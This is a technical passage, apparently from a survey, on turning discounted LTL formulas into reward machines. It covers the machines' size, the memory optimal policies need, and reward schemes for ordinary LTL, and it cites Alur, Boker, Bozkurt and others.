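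### "Eventually" as a set of delayed copies

F φ has the same value as the infinite disjunction

φ ∨ X φ ∨ X² φ ∨ X³ φ ∨ …

The machine for Xⁱ φ is the machine for φ started i steps late. The machine for F φ therefore starts a new copy of the machine for φ at every step and keeps its own total equal to the highest total among the copies. Only finitely many copies matter at any time.

A state of this machine consists of a number v and a set S. The set contains a pair (q, ζ) for each copy that could still win, where q is the copy's state and ζ is its total minus the highest total, divided by λⁿ. The leading copy has ζ = 0 and the others have values between −1 and 0. The number v is the scaled difference that a new copy, with a total of 0, would have. At the start, v = 0 and S contains one copy with ζ = 0. On each label, the machine does the following:

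1. For each copy in S, it adds the copy's reward on this label to its ζ. The largest of these sums is m, and the machine pays m.
2. Each ζ becomes (ζ + the copy's reward − m)/λ. Copies whose new ζ is −1 or less drop out.
3. v becomes (v − m)/λ. If this is above −1, a new copy joins S with ζ = v. Otherwise v stays at −1 from then on, and no new copies start.

For F p at λ = 0.9, the copies started before the first p receive no reward, so v stays at 0. The copy that reads the first p receives 0.1 on that step and then has the highest total. Seven steps later, no new copy can overtake its total, and v has reached −1.

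Alur and colleagues prove that this machine is finite by dividing a run into phases. Before any copy has earned a reward, v and every ζ are 0, so S is a set of states of the machine for φ, and there are finitely many such sets. After the first positive reward, v is negative and its absolute value grows by a factor of at least 1/λ per step, so v reaches −1 after a bounded number of steps. From then on, the machine computes the maximum of a fixed, finite number of copies, and the argument for "or" applies with more than two machines.

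### "Until" as a set of sets

The formula φ U ψ also unrolls into an infinite disjunction:

ψ ∨ (X ψ ∧ φ) ∨ (X² ψ ∧ φ ∧ X φ) ∨ …

Each term is a conjunction, so its value is the smallest value among its parts. For each term that could still be the best, the machine therefore keeps a set containing one copy of the machine for ψ and several copies of the machine for φ, all started at different times. It drops a copy when that copy's ζ reaches 1, because the copy's total is then too high to be the smallest in the term. It drops a whole term when the term's smallest part is too far behind the best term.

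The state also contains v, as before, and a set I that contains only the copies of φ. When a new term starts, its copies of φ come from I, because φ has been accumulating rewards since step 0. On each label, the machine adds each copy's reward to its ζ, takes the smallest sum within each term, and outputs the largest of these sums as the reward.

At λ = 0.9, the machine for ¬*stairs* U *charger* gives a reward of 0.1 at every step, starting when the robot reaches the charger. If the robot touches the stairs first, it gets no reward.

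Alur and colleagues prove this case in less detail than the others. They write out a lemma about the running totals and otherwise rely on the similarity with "eventually". Their sketch of the finiteness proof incorrectly sets every ζ to 0 until the formula has earned something, but copies of φ can earn rewards before that. In p U q, for example, a copy of p has ζ = (1 − λ)/λ after its first instalment. The argument still works, because a positive ζ grows by a factor of at least 1/λ per step and the copy drops out when ζ reaches 1. The printed rule also adds a new copy of φ to I with the updated value of v. It should use the old value, because the copy reads the current label. Programming the rule as printed gives wrong values of ζ for some formulas.

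### Rewards that arrive late

Spreading the reward over several steps makes the construction work, but it separates rewards from the events that earn them. In the run of F *a* ∨ G *b*, the decisive event is the *a* at step 4, but the machine gives no reward for it until step 9. It has already given 0.271 for G *b*, which turned out to have the lower value, and it has to count this towards the reward for F *a*. It could not have withheld the first three rewards, because G *b* would have required them if *b* had never failed.

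Many training programs end an episode as soon as the agent reaches its goal, which cuts off any rewards due after that point. A robot that arrives at the charger at step 2 would then receive only one reward, worth 0.081, instead of a series worth 0.81 in total. The program has to either let the episode continue or give the remaining rewards all at once.

Once the machine is complete, a designer can move the payments forward without changing any trace's total. The method, known as potential-based reward shaping, assigns a number Φ(q) to each machine state, with 0 for the initial state, and replaces the reward for a transition from q to q′ by

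r + λΦ(q′) − Φ(q)

In the discounted sum, the Φ terms of successive steps cancel. It is useful to set Φ(q) to the value of all remaining rewards in states where the trace can no longer affect them, and to 0 in all other states. The machine for ¬*stairs* U *charger* then gives a single reward of 1 on reaching the charger, like the two-state machine described earlier. The machine for F *a* ∨ G *b* gives 0.587 at step 4 of the example and nothing afterwards, and the total is still 0.271 + 0.9⁴ × 0.587 = 0.656.

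The designer should do this only at the end, because a lump sum of 1 violates the third invariant. Applying another "or" to the altered machine could drop the wrong part, because the machine that is behind could gain more than the threshold allows for.

### Maxima of other reward machines

The construction for "or" can fail for reward machines that don't come from formulas, even at λ = 0.9. Suppose machine 1 always gives a reward of 0, and machine 2 has a single state and gives a reward equal to the number on the current label, which is 9, 0 or −9. The maximum of their totals is machine 2's total if that is positive, and 0 otherwise.

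Let ζ be the lead of machine 2, scaled as before. After a first label of 9, ζ is 9/0.9 = 10. From then on, let the label be −9 whenever ζ is at least 9, and 0 otherwise. The values of ζ begin

10, 10⁄9, 100⁄81, 1000⁄729, …

and stay between 0 and 10 forever. They never repeat, because each step adds a factor of 9 to the denominator that nothing cancels.

A reward machine needs a separate state for each of these values. Suppose the lead after n steps is ζ. If every later label is 0, the maximum is worth 0.9ⁿζ. If every later label is −9, machine 2 ends up below 0 and the maximum is worth 0. The two continuations differ in value by 0.9ⁿζ. In a reward machine, they differ by 0.9ⁿ times a number that depends only on the machine's state after n steps. Prefixes with different values of ζ must therefore lead to different states, and a finite machine does not have enough states.

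The problem arises because machine 2 gives three different rewards within one component, so a trace can move ζ up and down inside the interval indefinitely. In machines built from formulas, ζ can change direction only when one of the machines moves to a new component, which can happen only finitely often. The size of the rewards is not the cause, because the problem remains after adding 9 to every reward of both machines and then dividing by 180, which brings them all into the range from 0 to 0.1, as the third invariant requires.

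The example is a variant of one by Boker and Henzinger (2014), in *Exact and Approximate Determinization of Discounted-Sum Automata*. A discounted-sum automaton adds up weights as a reward machine does, but it may be nondeterministic, so it can have several runs on the same trace. The trace's value is the lowest total among these runs. Boker and Henzinger construct an automaton that chooses at the start between adding 0 at every step and adding the numbers on the labels. They prove that no deterministic automaton computes the same values if the discount factor is a rational number other than ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. Since their automaton computes the minimum of two deterministic ones, a deterministic automaton cannot always compute such a minimum at these discount factors. The same is true of maxima, because reversing the signs of all the weights turns a minimum into a maximum. For a discount factor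 of 0.4, Boker and Henzinger also give two deterministic automata whose maximum cannot be computed even by a nondeterministic automaton.

The problem disappears when λ is ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, because dividing by λ then means multiplying by a whole number. If all the rewards are fractions with a common denominator d, every value of ζ is also a multiple of 1/d. Only finitely many such multiples lie in a bounded interval, and any two machines with the same factor have a machine for their maximum. But the largest of these factors is ½, which has a half-life of one step. Reinforcement learning uses larger factors, for which the construction depends on the second invariant. Boker and Hefetz (2025) show in *Discounted-Sum Automata with Multiple Discount Factors* that automata also lose these properties if they can choose freely among ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on for each transition.

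Sums are easier than maxima. To add two reward machines with the same λ, it is enough to run them side by side and add their rewards. A machine can therefore also compute the average of two formulas by paying the average of the two rewards. Under uniform discounting, an averaging operator would therefore fit into the construction with a small change to the second invariant. The reward within a component must still be constant, but it can be any number from 0 to 1 − λ. If two machines in a disjunction pay constant rewards c₁ and c₂, there is one value,

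ζ = −(c₁ − c₂)/(1 − λ)

at which ζ stays put. From any other value it moves steadily away, until it leaves the interval. The number of states therefore remains finite for "or", and the same reasoning extends to the sets of copies for "eventually" and "until". The undecidability result of Almagor and colleagues for averaging does not apply here, because every operator is discounted.

### How large the machines get

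Alur and colleagues prove that the machines are finite but give no bound on their size. Even small formulas can produce large machines. For F p, two states are enough, one that gives no reward until p occurs and one that gives a reward of 1 − λ at every step afterwards. Their construction produces six states at λ = ⅔, and the number grows quickly with λ because the machine keeps copies that started after the first p. Most of these copies are redundant. If two copies are in the same state, the one with the lower ζ can never overtake the other, and Alur and colleagues point out that the machine can drop it.

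| λ | States for F p, all copies kept | States for F p, losing duplicates dropped |
|---|---|---|
| ⅔ | 6 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 225 | 15 |
| 0.99 | more than 10²⁰ | 139 |

Dropping duplicates reduces the size to about twice the half-life. Without this step, the size would grow exponentially with the half-life, making the construction too large to use for any realistic task.

"Or" can also require many states. The machines for F *a* and G *b* have only two states each, but the machine for F *a* ∨ G *b* has about 1,100 at λ = 0.9. In roughly 1,000 of them, *a* has already happened and *b* has already failed, so the rest of the trace can't change the value. The machine keeps running only until one total overtakes the other or ζ leaves the interval. This takes longest when ζ starts just above −1. For example, if *b* fails at step 4 and *a* arrives at step 10, F *a* has the higher value, 0.349 to 0.344,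 but the comparison continues until step 58. Moving the rewards forward, as described above, makes all these states equivalent, and merging them into one leaves a little over 100 states in total.

Some formulas need large machines under any construction. The formula F(p ∧ X²⁰ q), where X²⁰ stands for twenty X's in a row, is true if q holds exactly 20 steps after some step where p holds. Until that happens, the machine has to track which of the last 20 steps had p true, because any of them could still lead to success. There are 2²⁰ possibilities, so the machine needs more than a million states. Boker and Henzinger found the same kind of growth for discounted-sum automata. When 1/λ is a whole number, as with λ = ½, they can convert any automaton with n states into a deterministic one with at most mⁿ states, where m depends on the weights. They also prove that some automata need exponentially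 many.

A designer who can accept a small error has another option. Boker and Henzinger handle the difficult discount factors by rounding the gaps between runs to a fixed grid, and the same can be done with ζ. Rounding ζ at step n by an amount e is equivalent to changing one machine's total by λⁿe, so later rounding errors count for less. If the grid has spacing h, each error is at most h/2 and all of them together come to at most

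h / (2(1 − λ))

For an error of at most 0.01 at λ = 0.9, a spacing of 0.002 is enough, which gives about 1,000 possible values of ζ for each pair of states. At λ = 0.99 there are about 10,000. These counts are upper limits for any two machines whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 − λ, including those for which no exact machine exists. The number of values grows in proportion to the half-life, while the number of label records grows exponentially.

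## Optimal policies and the memory they need

Once a formula has a reward machine, finding the best policy is an ordinary discounted-reward problem, and the machine's state serves as the policy's memory. The memory needed grows with the discount factor. If a formula mixes several discount factors, the best policy may need infinite memory.

### Solving the product

To find a policy, we combine the environment and the machine into a larger MDP, called the product. Its states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state and a machine state. When the agent takes action a in the pair (s, q), the machine reads the label L(s), outputs the reward r(q, L(s)) and moves to q′ = δ(q, L(s)), while the environment moves to s′ with its usual probability P(s′ | s, a). The machine state q holds everything about the past that can affect later rewards.

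Let W(s, q) be the highest expected discounted sum that the agent can collect from the pair (s, q) onwards. It satisfies the equation

W(s, q) = r(q, L(s)) + λ · max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · W(s′, q′)

where the sum runs over all next states s′. W(s₀, q₀) is the best expected satisfaction value, and an agent that takes a maximising action in every pair follows an optimal policy.

We can solve the equation by hand for the cleaning robot with the task ¬*stairs* U *charger*, working backwards from the charger. We take λ = 0.9 and a slip probability of 0.2. With the two-state machine, reaching the charger with the task still open is worth 1, so the corridor is worth 0.9. From the hall, the corridor route is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648, the three-step detour is worth 0.9³ = 0.729, and the route over the stairs is worth 0, so the robot takes the detour.

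Larger products have to be solved by computer. Value iteration starts with W = 0 everywhere and applies the equation repeatedly. All values lie between 0 and 1, and each round multiplies the error by at most λ, so at λ = 0.9 every estimate is within 0.01 of the true value after 44 rounds. A policy that acts on these estimates can fall short of the best policy's value by up to 2λ/(1 − λ) times their error, here 18 times, so finding a policy within 0.01 of the best may take 72 rounds. Policy iteration calculates the exact value of one policy, switches to a better action wherever there is one, and repeats until no switch helps. Linear programming finds the smallest numbers W(s, q) that are at least as large as the right-hand side of the equation for every action, and takes time polynomial in the size of the product.

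If the transition probabilities are unknown, the agent can run any learning algorithm for discounted rewards on these pairs, without building the product in advance. Since the agent knows the machine, after observing one move from s to s′ it can also work out what would have happened in every other machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this to learn from each step several times.

Alur and colleagues define a finite-memory policy as a finite set of memory states, an initial memory state, a rule for updating the memory after each step, and a rule for choosing an action from the memory and the environment state. The reward machine provides the first three, and solving the product MDP provides the last. Under uniform discounting, an algorithm can therefore compute an optimal finite-memory policy for any formula in any MDP.

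Many tasks need little memory. For F *charger*, the best action depends only on where the robot is. A taxi also has to remember whether it has picked up its passenger.

In some tasks the policy has to remember how large a penalty it has already incurred. Suppose a robot on patrol has the task GF *post*, with both factors at 0.9, and can be at its post only on every other step. If it is there at every even step, its worst gap has a penalty of 0.09. It has to keep patrolling until step 22, because an endless gap has a penalty below 0.09 only if it begins at step 23 or later. If the robot was instead locked out from step 1 to step 5, that gap already has a penalty of 0.369, and no absence that begins at step 10 or later can lower the score further. At step 10, a robot that was locked out can therefore stop patrolling without lowering its score, while one that was at its post at every even step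 has to continue, even if both are in the same place.

Alur and colleagues prove these results but report no experiments. *DeepLTL*, which trains agents on many formulas at once, leaves combining its method with Alur and colleagues' reward scheme to later work. No one appears to have published an implementation since, so it is unknown how well agents learn from these machines in practice.

### Competing goals

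Alur and colleagues show that a policy may have to count. Their example is the contradiction G p ∧ F ¬p, which still has a best compromise under discounting.

Their MDP has two states, s₁ where p is true and s₂ where it is false. In s₁ the agent can stay or leave, and after leaving it remains in s₂ forever. If it first reaches s₂ at step k, the formula is worth min{1 − λᵏ, λᵏ}. At λ = 0.9 the candidates near the optimum are these:

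| First step in s₂ | Value of G p | Value of F ¬p | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.410 | 0.590 | 0.410 |
| 6 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.469 |
| 7 | 0.522 | 0.478 | 0.478 |
| 8 | 0.570 | 0.430 | 0.430 |

The best policy spends seven steps in s₁, so it has to choose "stay" six times and then "leave", all in the same environment state. This requires at least seven memory states, because a policy with the same memory at two of the seven decisions would have to behave the same way after both.

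Without memory, the agent can only leave at once, which scores 0.1, stay forever, which scores 0, or leave with a fixed probability at each step. The best probability is about 0.16, which scores 0.279 on average, little more than half the counting policy's score.

The counter is visible in the reward machine. The two halves of the formula are each other's negations, so G p ∧ F ¬p is the same as ¬(F ¬p ∨ G p), and its machine comes from the construction for "or". While p holds, the machine for G p pays 0.1 at every step and the machine for F ¬p pays nothing. After n such steps, the scaled difference is

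ζ = 1 − λ⁻ⁿ

and takes the values 0, −0.111, −0.235, −0.372, −0.524, −0.694 and −0.882. The next value, −1.091, is below −1 and ends the comparison. Each value of ζ corresponds to one value of n, so the machine counts steps although no part of its definition mentions a count. In the product, the optimal policy stays at the first six values and leaves at −0.882.

Once ζ has passed −1, the value of the conjunction depends only on F ¬p, and each further step in s₁ reduces that value by a tenth.

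The two halves balance where λᵏ is one half, so the ideal length of stay is the half-life of the discount:

| λ | Half-life in steps | Best stay in s₁ | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 7 | 0.478 |
| 0.99 | 69.0 | 69 | 0.4998 |
| 0.999 | 692.8 | 693 | 0.4999 |

Each additional 9 in λ (from 0.99 to 0.999, for example) makes the required memory about ten times as large, even though the formula and the environment stay the same. For plain LTL, the memory an optimal policy needs depends only on the formula. Leaving at random does not remove the need for memory, because as λ approaches 1, the best score without memory falls to about 0.26 while the best score with a counter approaches 0.5.

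### When the discount factors differ

With different discount factors, the agent may need to count without any limit. Alur and colleagues prove this with a three-state MDP, which we can adapt to the cleaning robot. The robot waits in the hall until a door opens, which may happen at any step. It then enters a room and starts cleaning. At every step in the room it can stay or go to its charger, and it never leaves the charger again. Its task is

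F₁G₂ *cleaning* ∧ F₂ *charger*

with λ₁ < λ₂. The robot should have an early and long cleaning session, and should also get to the charger soon.

If the robot waits for k₀ steps and then cleans for k₁ steps, the value of the formula is

min{λ₁^k₀ · (1 − λ₂^k₁), λ₂^(k₀ + k₁)}

where the first term is the value of the cleaning session and the second the value of reaching the charger. The robot cannot influence k₀, but it can choose k₁. A longer session raises the first term and lowers the second, so the ideal length γ, if we allow fractions of a step, makes them equal:

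λ₁^k₀ · (1 − λ₂^γ) = λ₂^k₀ · λ₂^γ

Dividing by λ₁^k₀ and solving for γ gives

γ = log(1 + (λ₂/λ₁)^k₀) / log(1/λ₂)

Since λ₂/λ₁ is above 1, γ grows without limit as the wait gets longer. These are the results for λ₁ = 0.8 and λ₂ = 0.9, where the row for a wait of 0 is only for comparison, as the robot always spends at least one step in the hall:

| Wait k₀ | Ideal stay γ | Best whole number of steps | Value of the formula |
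|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 | 7 | 0.478 |
| 1 | 7.2 | 7 | 0.417 |
| 5 | 9.8 | 10 | 0.206 |
| 10 | 13.7 | 13 | 0.080 |
| 20 | 23.2 | 23 | 0.011 |
| 40 | 44.8 | 44 | 0.00013 |

After a wait of ten steps, no cleaning session can score more than 0.8¹⁰ = 0.107, while going almost straight to the charger would still score about 0.3 for the other half of the formula. The formula's value is the lower of the two scores, so the robot can clean for longer. For long waits, each extra step in the hall lengthens the best cleaning session by about 1.1 steps.

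A finite-memory policy can't follow this rule. Suppose it has 100 memory states. The state it is in when the robot enters the room determines how long the robot cleans, or with what probabilities if the policy is random. Now take 101 waiting times that are far enough apart that no two share a best cleaning time. At least two of them can leave the memory in the same state. The policy then behaves the same way after both, so it is wrong for at least one. Each waiting time has a positive probability, so the policy's expected value is strictly below the optimum. The same argument works for any finite number of states. A policy with an unbounded counter can attain the optimum by choosing the best cleaning time after every wait.

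If the two factors are equal, λ₂/λ₁ is 1 and γ is the half-life, however long the robot waits. Each step in the hall then multiplies both halves of the formula by the same number, so the robot doesn't need to remember how long it waited. It also matters which factor is larger. With λ₁ = 0.9 and λ₂ = 0.8, γ shrinks as the wait grows, and the best session lasts one step for any wait of ten steps or more, so the robot only has to count to ten.

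### Where the construction breaks down

The scaled difference ζ works because λⁿ bounds how much either machine can still gain after n steps, so both can be measured in units of λⁿ.

No such unit exists when the discount factors differ. In F₁ *a* ∨ F₂ *b* with λ₁ = 0.8 and λ₂ = 0.9, after n empty steps F₁ *a* can still be worth at most 0.8ⁿ and F₂ *b* at most 0.9ⁿ. Dividing by 0.8ⁿ turns the second bound into 1.125ⁿ, which grows without limit. To know whether one side has won, the machine would need n as well as the gap.

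No reward machine computes this formula, whatever its discount factor λ. Suppose the first n labels are empty. If *a* comes next and nothing follows it, the formula is worth 0.8ⁿ more than if no proposition is ever true. If *b* comes next instead, it is worth 0.9ⁿ more. In a reward machine, each of these differences must equal λⁿ times a number that depends only on the machine's state after n steps. Dividing the second difference by the first cancels λⁿ, so the state alone must determine the ratio, 1.125ⁿ. This is impossible because the ratio is different for every n and the machine has only finitely many states.

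Finite memory is still enough for some formulas with different discount factors. In the taxi task F₁(*pickup* ∧ F₂ *dropoff*), the factor is 0.9 while waiting for the pickup and 0.99 while riding, so only one applies at any time. A machine that switches factors at the pickup computes the value with three states. Value iteration works as before on the product, with the current factor in place of λ, so there is an optimal policy that uses only these three states as memory.

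Boker and Hefetz study a similar distinction for discounted-sum automata. If an automaton may choose its discount factors freely, it is undecidable even whether one automaton's values always bound another's. They define "tidy" automata, in which the discount factor at each step depends only on the part of the trace read so far. Every run on a trace then uses the same factors, and the automata remain closed under minimum and maximum. Tidiness rules out the discounting in F₁ *a* ∨ F₂ *b*, where the two sides discount the same step differently. Their results are for the factors ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, and do not concern policies.

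### Near-optimal policies and an open problem

A policy with finite memory can come as close to optimal as the designer likes. The first T steps of a trace determine the value of any strictly discounted formula to within ε, so the policy can record the labels for T steps and then act arbitrarily.

The cleaning robot needs much less than a full record. After a wait of more than 20 steps, the formula's value is less than 0.8²¹ ≈ 0.0092 whatever the robot does. A policy that counts the wait up to 20 and treats every longer wait as 20 is therefore within 0.01 of the best expected value, however rarely the door opens. If the door opens with probability ½ at each step, the best policy has an expected value of 0.359, and a policy that ignores the wait and always cleans for seven steps has 0.348.

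Alur and colleagues compare task languages by whether finite-memory policies can be optimal, whether an algorithm can compute an optimal policy for a known MDP, and whether the tasks are learnable:

| Task language | Optimal finite-memory policy always exists | Algorithm for an optimal policy in a known MDP | PAC-MDP learnable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward machines with discounted rewards | yes | yes | yes |
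| LTL | yes | yes | no |
| Discounted LTL, one shared factor | yes | yes | yes |
| Discounted LTL, different factors | no | open | yes |

The decidability of policy synthesis for general discounted LTL was described as an open problem in 2023, and no solution appears to have been published since. The theorem on infinite memory does not settle the question, because a policy that needs infinite memory can still have a finite description. In the example, a short program with a counter describes the optimal policy completely, and an algorithm might be able to find such programs for every formula.

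An algorithm can approximate the optimal value of any strictly discounted formula to any desired accuracy by unrolling the MDP for enough steps. To decide whether the optimal value is at least v, it can increase the accuracy until the answer is clear. This works whenever the optimal value differs from v. If the two are equal, the algorithm never stops, because at every level of accuracy the value might still be slightly below v. A complete decision procedure therefore needs a way to recognise equality.

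### Hitting a target exactly

Exact equality is also the difficulty in the target discounted-sum problem, which is simpler because it involves no formulas and only one discount factor. Given a discount factor, a finite set of whole numbers and a target t, the problem is to decide whether some infinite sequence of numbers from the set has a discounted sum of exactly t. Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues (2026) report that it is still open.

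To see why it is hard, let the numbers be 0 and 1 and let λ = ⅖. The largest possible sum is 5⁄3. For the target ½, the sequence must begin with 0, because ½ is less than 1. The remaining numbers, counted from the next step, must add up to ½ divided by ⅖, which is 5⁄4. The next number can't be 0, because all later steps together would contribute at most ⅔, so it must be 1. Every later choice is forced in the same way. After twelve choices the required remainder is 0.787, which is too small for a 1 and too large for a 0, so no sequence adds up to ½.

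For another target, the search might continue for a million steps without failing. If a remainder repeated, the sequence could loop forever and the answer would be yes. But the remainders may never repeat, because each step multiplies by 5⁄2 and can double the denominator. Nobody knows a general method for telling whether such a search will eventually fail. With λ = ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the denominators stay bounded, as they do for ζ, so either the search fails or a remainder must repeat.

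Bertrand and colleagues solve a probabilistic version of the problem, in which a finite Markov chain generates the sequence. Their algorithm computes the probability that the sum is exactly t, for any rational discount factor. They prove that a random sequence has probability 0 of hitting the target while producing infinitely many different remainders, so the algorithm only needs to consider sequences with finitely many, which a finite automaton can recognise. In an MDP, where an agent tries to hit the target, they can compute the best probability for finite-memory policies. Computing the best probability over all policies remains open, because it would also solve the original problem.

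Memory can make an extreme difference here. The paper contains an MDP in which a policy with infinite memory hits the target with probability 1 and every finite-memory policy with probability 0. The following game has the same property. At λ = ⅔, the agent collects 0 or 1 at each step and must reach a sum of exactly ½. It succeeds if it collects 1 whenever the required remainder is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. The remainders are then

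½, ¾, 9⁄8, 3⁄16, 9⁄32, …

In every sequence that adds up to ½, the remainder's denominator doubles at each step and its numerator stays odd, so no remainder ever repeats. A deterministic finite-memory policy eventually repeats itself, so its sequence cannot add up to ½. A randomized finite-memory policy produces a Markov chain, so by the theorem its sequence also misses ½ with probability 1.

Discounted LTL never has a gap of this size, since for any ε > 0 a finite-memory policy can come within ε of the optimum. A small error in the sum changes a satisfaction value only slightly, but it means complete failure if the agent must hit a target exactly. The target problem and policy synthesis both depend on recognising equality, but this does not prove that solving one would solve the other.

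A designer may also want to maximize the probability that the discounted sum reaches a threshold such as 0.5, which is an objective between an exact target and an average. For F *charger* at λ = 0.9, this threshold is a deadline, because a value of at least 0.5 means that the robot arrives by step 6. For more complex rewards, the best action can depend on how much reward the agent has collected so far, so the product of environment and reward machine no longer contains enough information to choose it.

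*Categorizer Automata for Discounted-Sum Payoffs* (Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing information. For each threshold, its automaton tracks a "gap value", the amount the remaining rewards must add up to for the total to equal the threshold. Like ζ, the gap value is a difference that the automaton rescales at every step. Once it lies outside the range the remaining rewards can reach, they can no longer change which side of the threshold the total ends up on. With several thresholds, the gap values move apart so quickly that at most one threshold is still undecided after a short initial phase. The number of states therefore grows only linearly with the number of thresholds.

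For the discount factors ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, this gives an exact algorithm and an optimal finite-memory policy for any objective that divides the possible sums into finitely many ranges and assigns a fixed utility to each. The problem is PSPACE-hard even for these discount factors. For other discount factors, some thresholds have no such automaton, and it is not known which thresholds have one. The method therefore does not work in general for discount factors such as 0.9 or 0.99.

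## Why rewards for ordinary LTL are less direct

If a discounted LTL formula uses one shared discount factor, a designer can translate it into rewards once and use them in any environment, with any learning algorithm for discounted rewards. In ordinary LTL, the agent maximises the probability of satisfying the formula, and no known translation into rewards keeps all of these advantages. Some translations work only if the designer picks parameters that suit the environment's unknown probabilities. Others use average rewards instead of discounted ones, or handle only some tasks.

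### Why discounted rewards cannot express "eventually"

Alur and colleagues (2021) proved that even F *charger* has no correct translation into discounted rewards. Suppose the robot can jump across a gap to the charger, with a 1% chance of getting stuck forever. It can also wait at a gate that opens with probability δ at each step and leads straight to the charger. If δ is above 0, a robot that waits is certain to arrive eventually, so waiting is the best policy for the formula.

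With a single reward of 1 on arrival and λ = 0.99, the jump is worth 0.98, while waiting is worth 0.49 if δ = 0.01. Raising λ to 0.9999 makes waiting slightly better for that δ. But if δ is 0.001, waiting is worth 0.909 even with the higher λ, and the jump is better again.

Cleverer rewards do not help, because the designer has to fix them before knowing the probabilities. In one possible building, the jump always succeeds and the gate never opens, so an immediate arrival must earn more than waiting forever by some margin. Because of discounting, all the rewards after some step t are together worth at most half of this margin. In another building, δ is so small that the gate almost certainly stays shut until step t, so waiting earns much less than an immediate arrival. If the jump's chance of success there is just below 1, jumping still earns more than waiting, although waiting is more likely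 to satisfy the formula.

The argument does not depend on the machine having finitely many states, so it also rules out rewards that depend on the robot's whole history. Tailoring the rewards to the building's states, actions and labels does not help either. A similar proof covers G ¬*stairs*.

### Automata with a jump

Most learning methods for LTL start from an automaton, usually a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA), which has two parts. The automaton starts in the first part and can jump to the second without reading a label. After the jump, its transitions are deterministic, and it accepts the trace if it visits accepting states infinitely often.

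For FG *charger*, the first part is a single state in which the automaton waits. The jump takes the automaton to an accepting state, where it remains as long as the robot is at the charger. If the robot leaves, the automaton enters a trap state and stays there. The jump is therefore a guess that the robot will never leave the charger again. Some guessing is necessary because no deterministic Büchi automaton recognises this formula.

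As with reward machines, the agent acts in the product of the environment and the automaton, but it has an extra action for each jump, and these actions change only the automaton's state. An agent that guesses wrongly cannot undo the guess in that episode, but it can guess differently in the next one.

A policy that maximises the probability of visiting accepting states infinitely often also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. It needs no memory beyond the automaton's state, so it is a finite-memory policy in the original environment. If the agent jumps too early on a trace that satisfies the formula, the automaton rejects the trace. This does not lower the maximum probability, because another policy produces the same trace and jumps later.

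The remaining problem is how to reward infinitely many visits. A simple scheme gives a fixed reward at each accepting state and discounts by a single factor λ. Alur and colleagues report that this does not always preserve the optimal policies, because frequent visits produce more discounted reward than rare ones. For the task GF *post*, with λ = 0.99 and a reward of 0.01 per visit, a robot that is always at its post receives a total of 1, and one that returns every 100 steps receives 0.016. The agent would therefore prefer a 2% chance of staying at the post forever to a patrol that is certain to satisfy the task.

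### Random exits and two discount factors

In 2019, Hahn and colleagues proposed a scheme in which the frequency of visits does not matter. Whenever the agent is in an accepting state, the run ends with a small probability e, and the agent tries to maximise the probability that this happens. With K visits to accepting states, that probability is

1 − (1 − e)ᴷ

and with infinitely many visits it is 1, however far apart they are. The weakness is that a run with many visits also gets credit if it later fails.

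For example, a robot with the task GF *post* may have two options. The old post is easy to reach, but at each step there the floor collapses with probability δ and the robot never sees a post again. It is certain to fail eventually. The way to the new post works with probability 0.9 and otherwise locks the robot out forever, but a robot that gets there can stay safely. The new post is thus the right choice for every δ above 0. Under the scheme it is worth 0.9, while the old post is worth

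e / (e + (1 − e)δ)

| Probability of collapse δ | Value of the old post at e = 0.01 | Values of e for which the new post wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.503 | below 0.083 |
| 0.001 | 0.910 | below 0.0089 |
| 0.0001 | 0.990 | below 0.00090 |
| 0.000001 | 0.9999 | below 0.000009 |

In each of these buildings a small enough e gives the right answer, but no single e works for every δ.

*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses two discount factors instead of random exits. The agent earns 1 − λ_B in each accepting state and nothing elsewhere. A step from an accepting state multiplies all later rewards by λ_B, and any other step multiplies them by a larger factor λ. If λ_B = 1 − e, the table above also describes this scheme. The new post then wins only if λ_B is above 0.991 when δ = 0.001, and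 above 0.999991 when δ = 0.000001.

The second factor introduces an error in the other direction, because long gaps between visits now cost a little. A robot that returns to its post every n steps, starting there, earns

(1 − λ_B) / (1 − λ_B · λⁿ⁻¹)

With the values from Bozkurt and colleagues' experiments, λ_B = 0.99 and λ = 0.99999, this is 0.991 for a gap of 10 steps, 0.911 for 100 and 0.504 for 1,000. An agent with these factors would prefer a 90% chance of a permanent post to a guaranteed patrol with a round of 1,000 steps. The scheme therefore requires 1 − λ to shrink faster than 1 − λ_B as both factors approach 1, for example by setting 1 − λ = (1 − λ_B)².

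Bozkurt and colleagues prove that under this condition the value of every policy tends to its satisfaction probability, and that once the discount factors exceed some threshold below 1, the best policy for the rewards is also the best policy for the formula. The product has finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so there is a smallest gap between their different satisfaction probabilities. The factors are close enough to 1 once every value is within half this gap of the true probability. However, the gap depends on the transition probabilities, so the theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value.

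The scheme works well on their two test problems. Both are grids in which a robot moves as intended with probability 0.8 and slips sideways otherwise. In the first, it has to settle in one of two kinds of safe cell without ever entering an unsafe one:

(FG *a* ∨ FG *b*) ∧ G ¬*c*

The product has 80 states. After 100,000 episodes of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, the robot chose a longer route with no risk of entering an unsafe cell over a short one with a 20% risk. For two cells from which the true probability is 0.8, it estimated 0.79 and 0.81. In the second problem, a robot in a nursery repeatedly checks on a baby, returns to its charger and fetches an adult if the baby wakes. The formula has six parts and the product has 940 states, but the robot again learned a policy that satisfies the formula.

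Alur and colleagues summarise both schemes as families of translations, with one translation for each choice of parameters, and the correct choice depends on the unknown probabilities. In practice, users of random exits pick a very small e by default. In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) argues that existing methods with optimality guarantees are impractical because such parameters are hard to choose and the methods need too many samples. The thesis presents a method that it describes as provably optimal and more sample-efficient. The method runs Q-learning on a product with an LDBA and adds "counterfactual imagining", which reuses observed steps for automaton states the agent was not in. It was tested on three small environments, so the results give little evidence about larger ones.

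### Discounting only the visits

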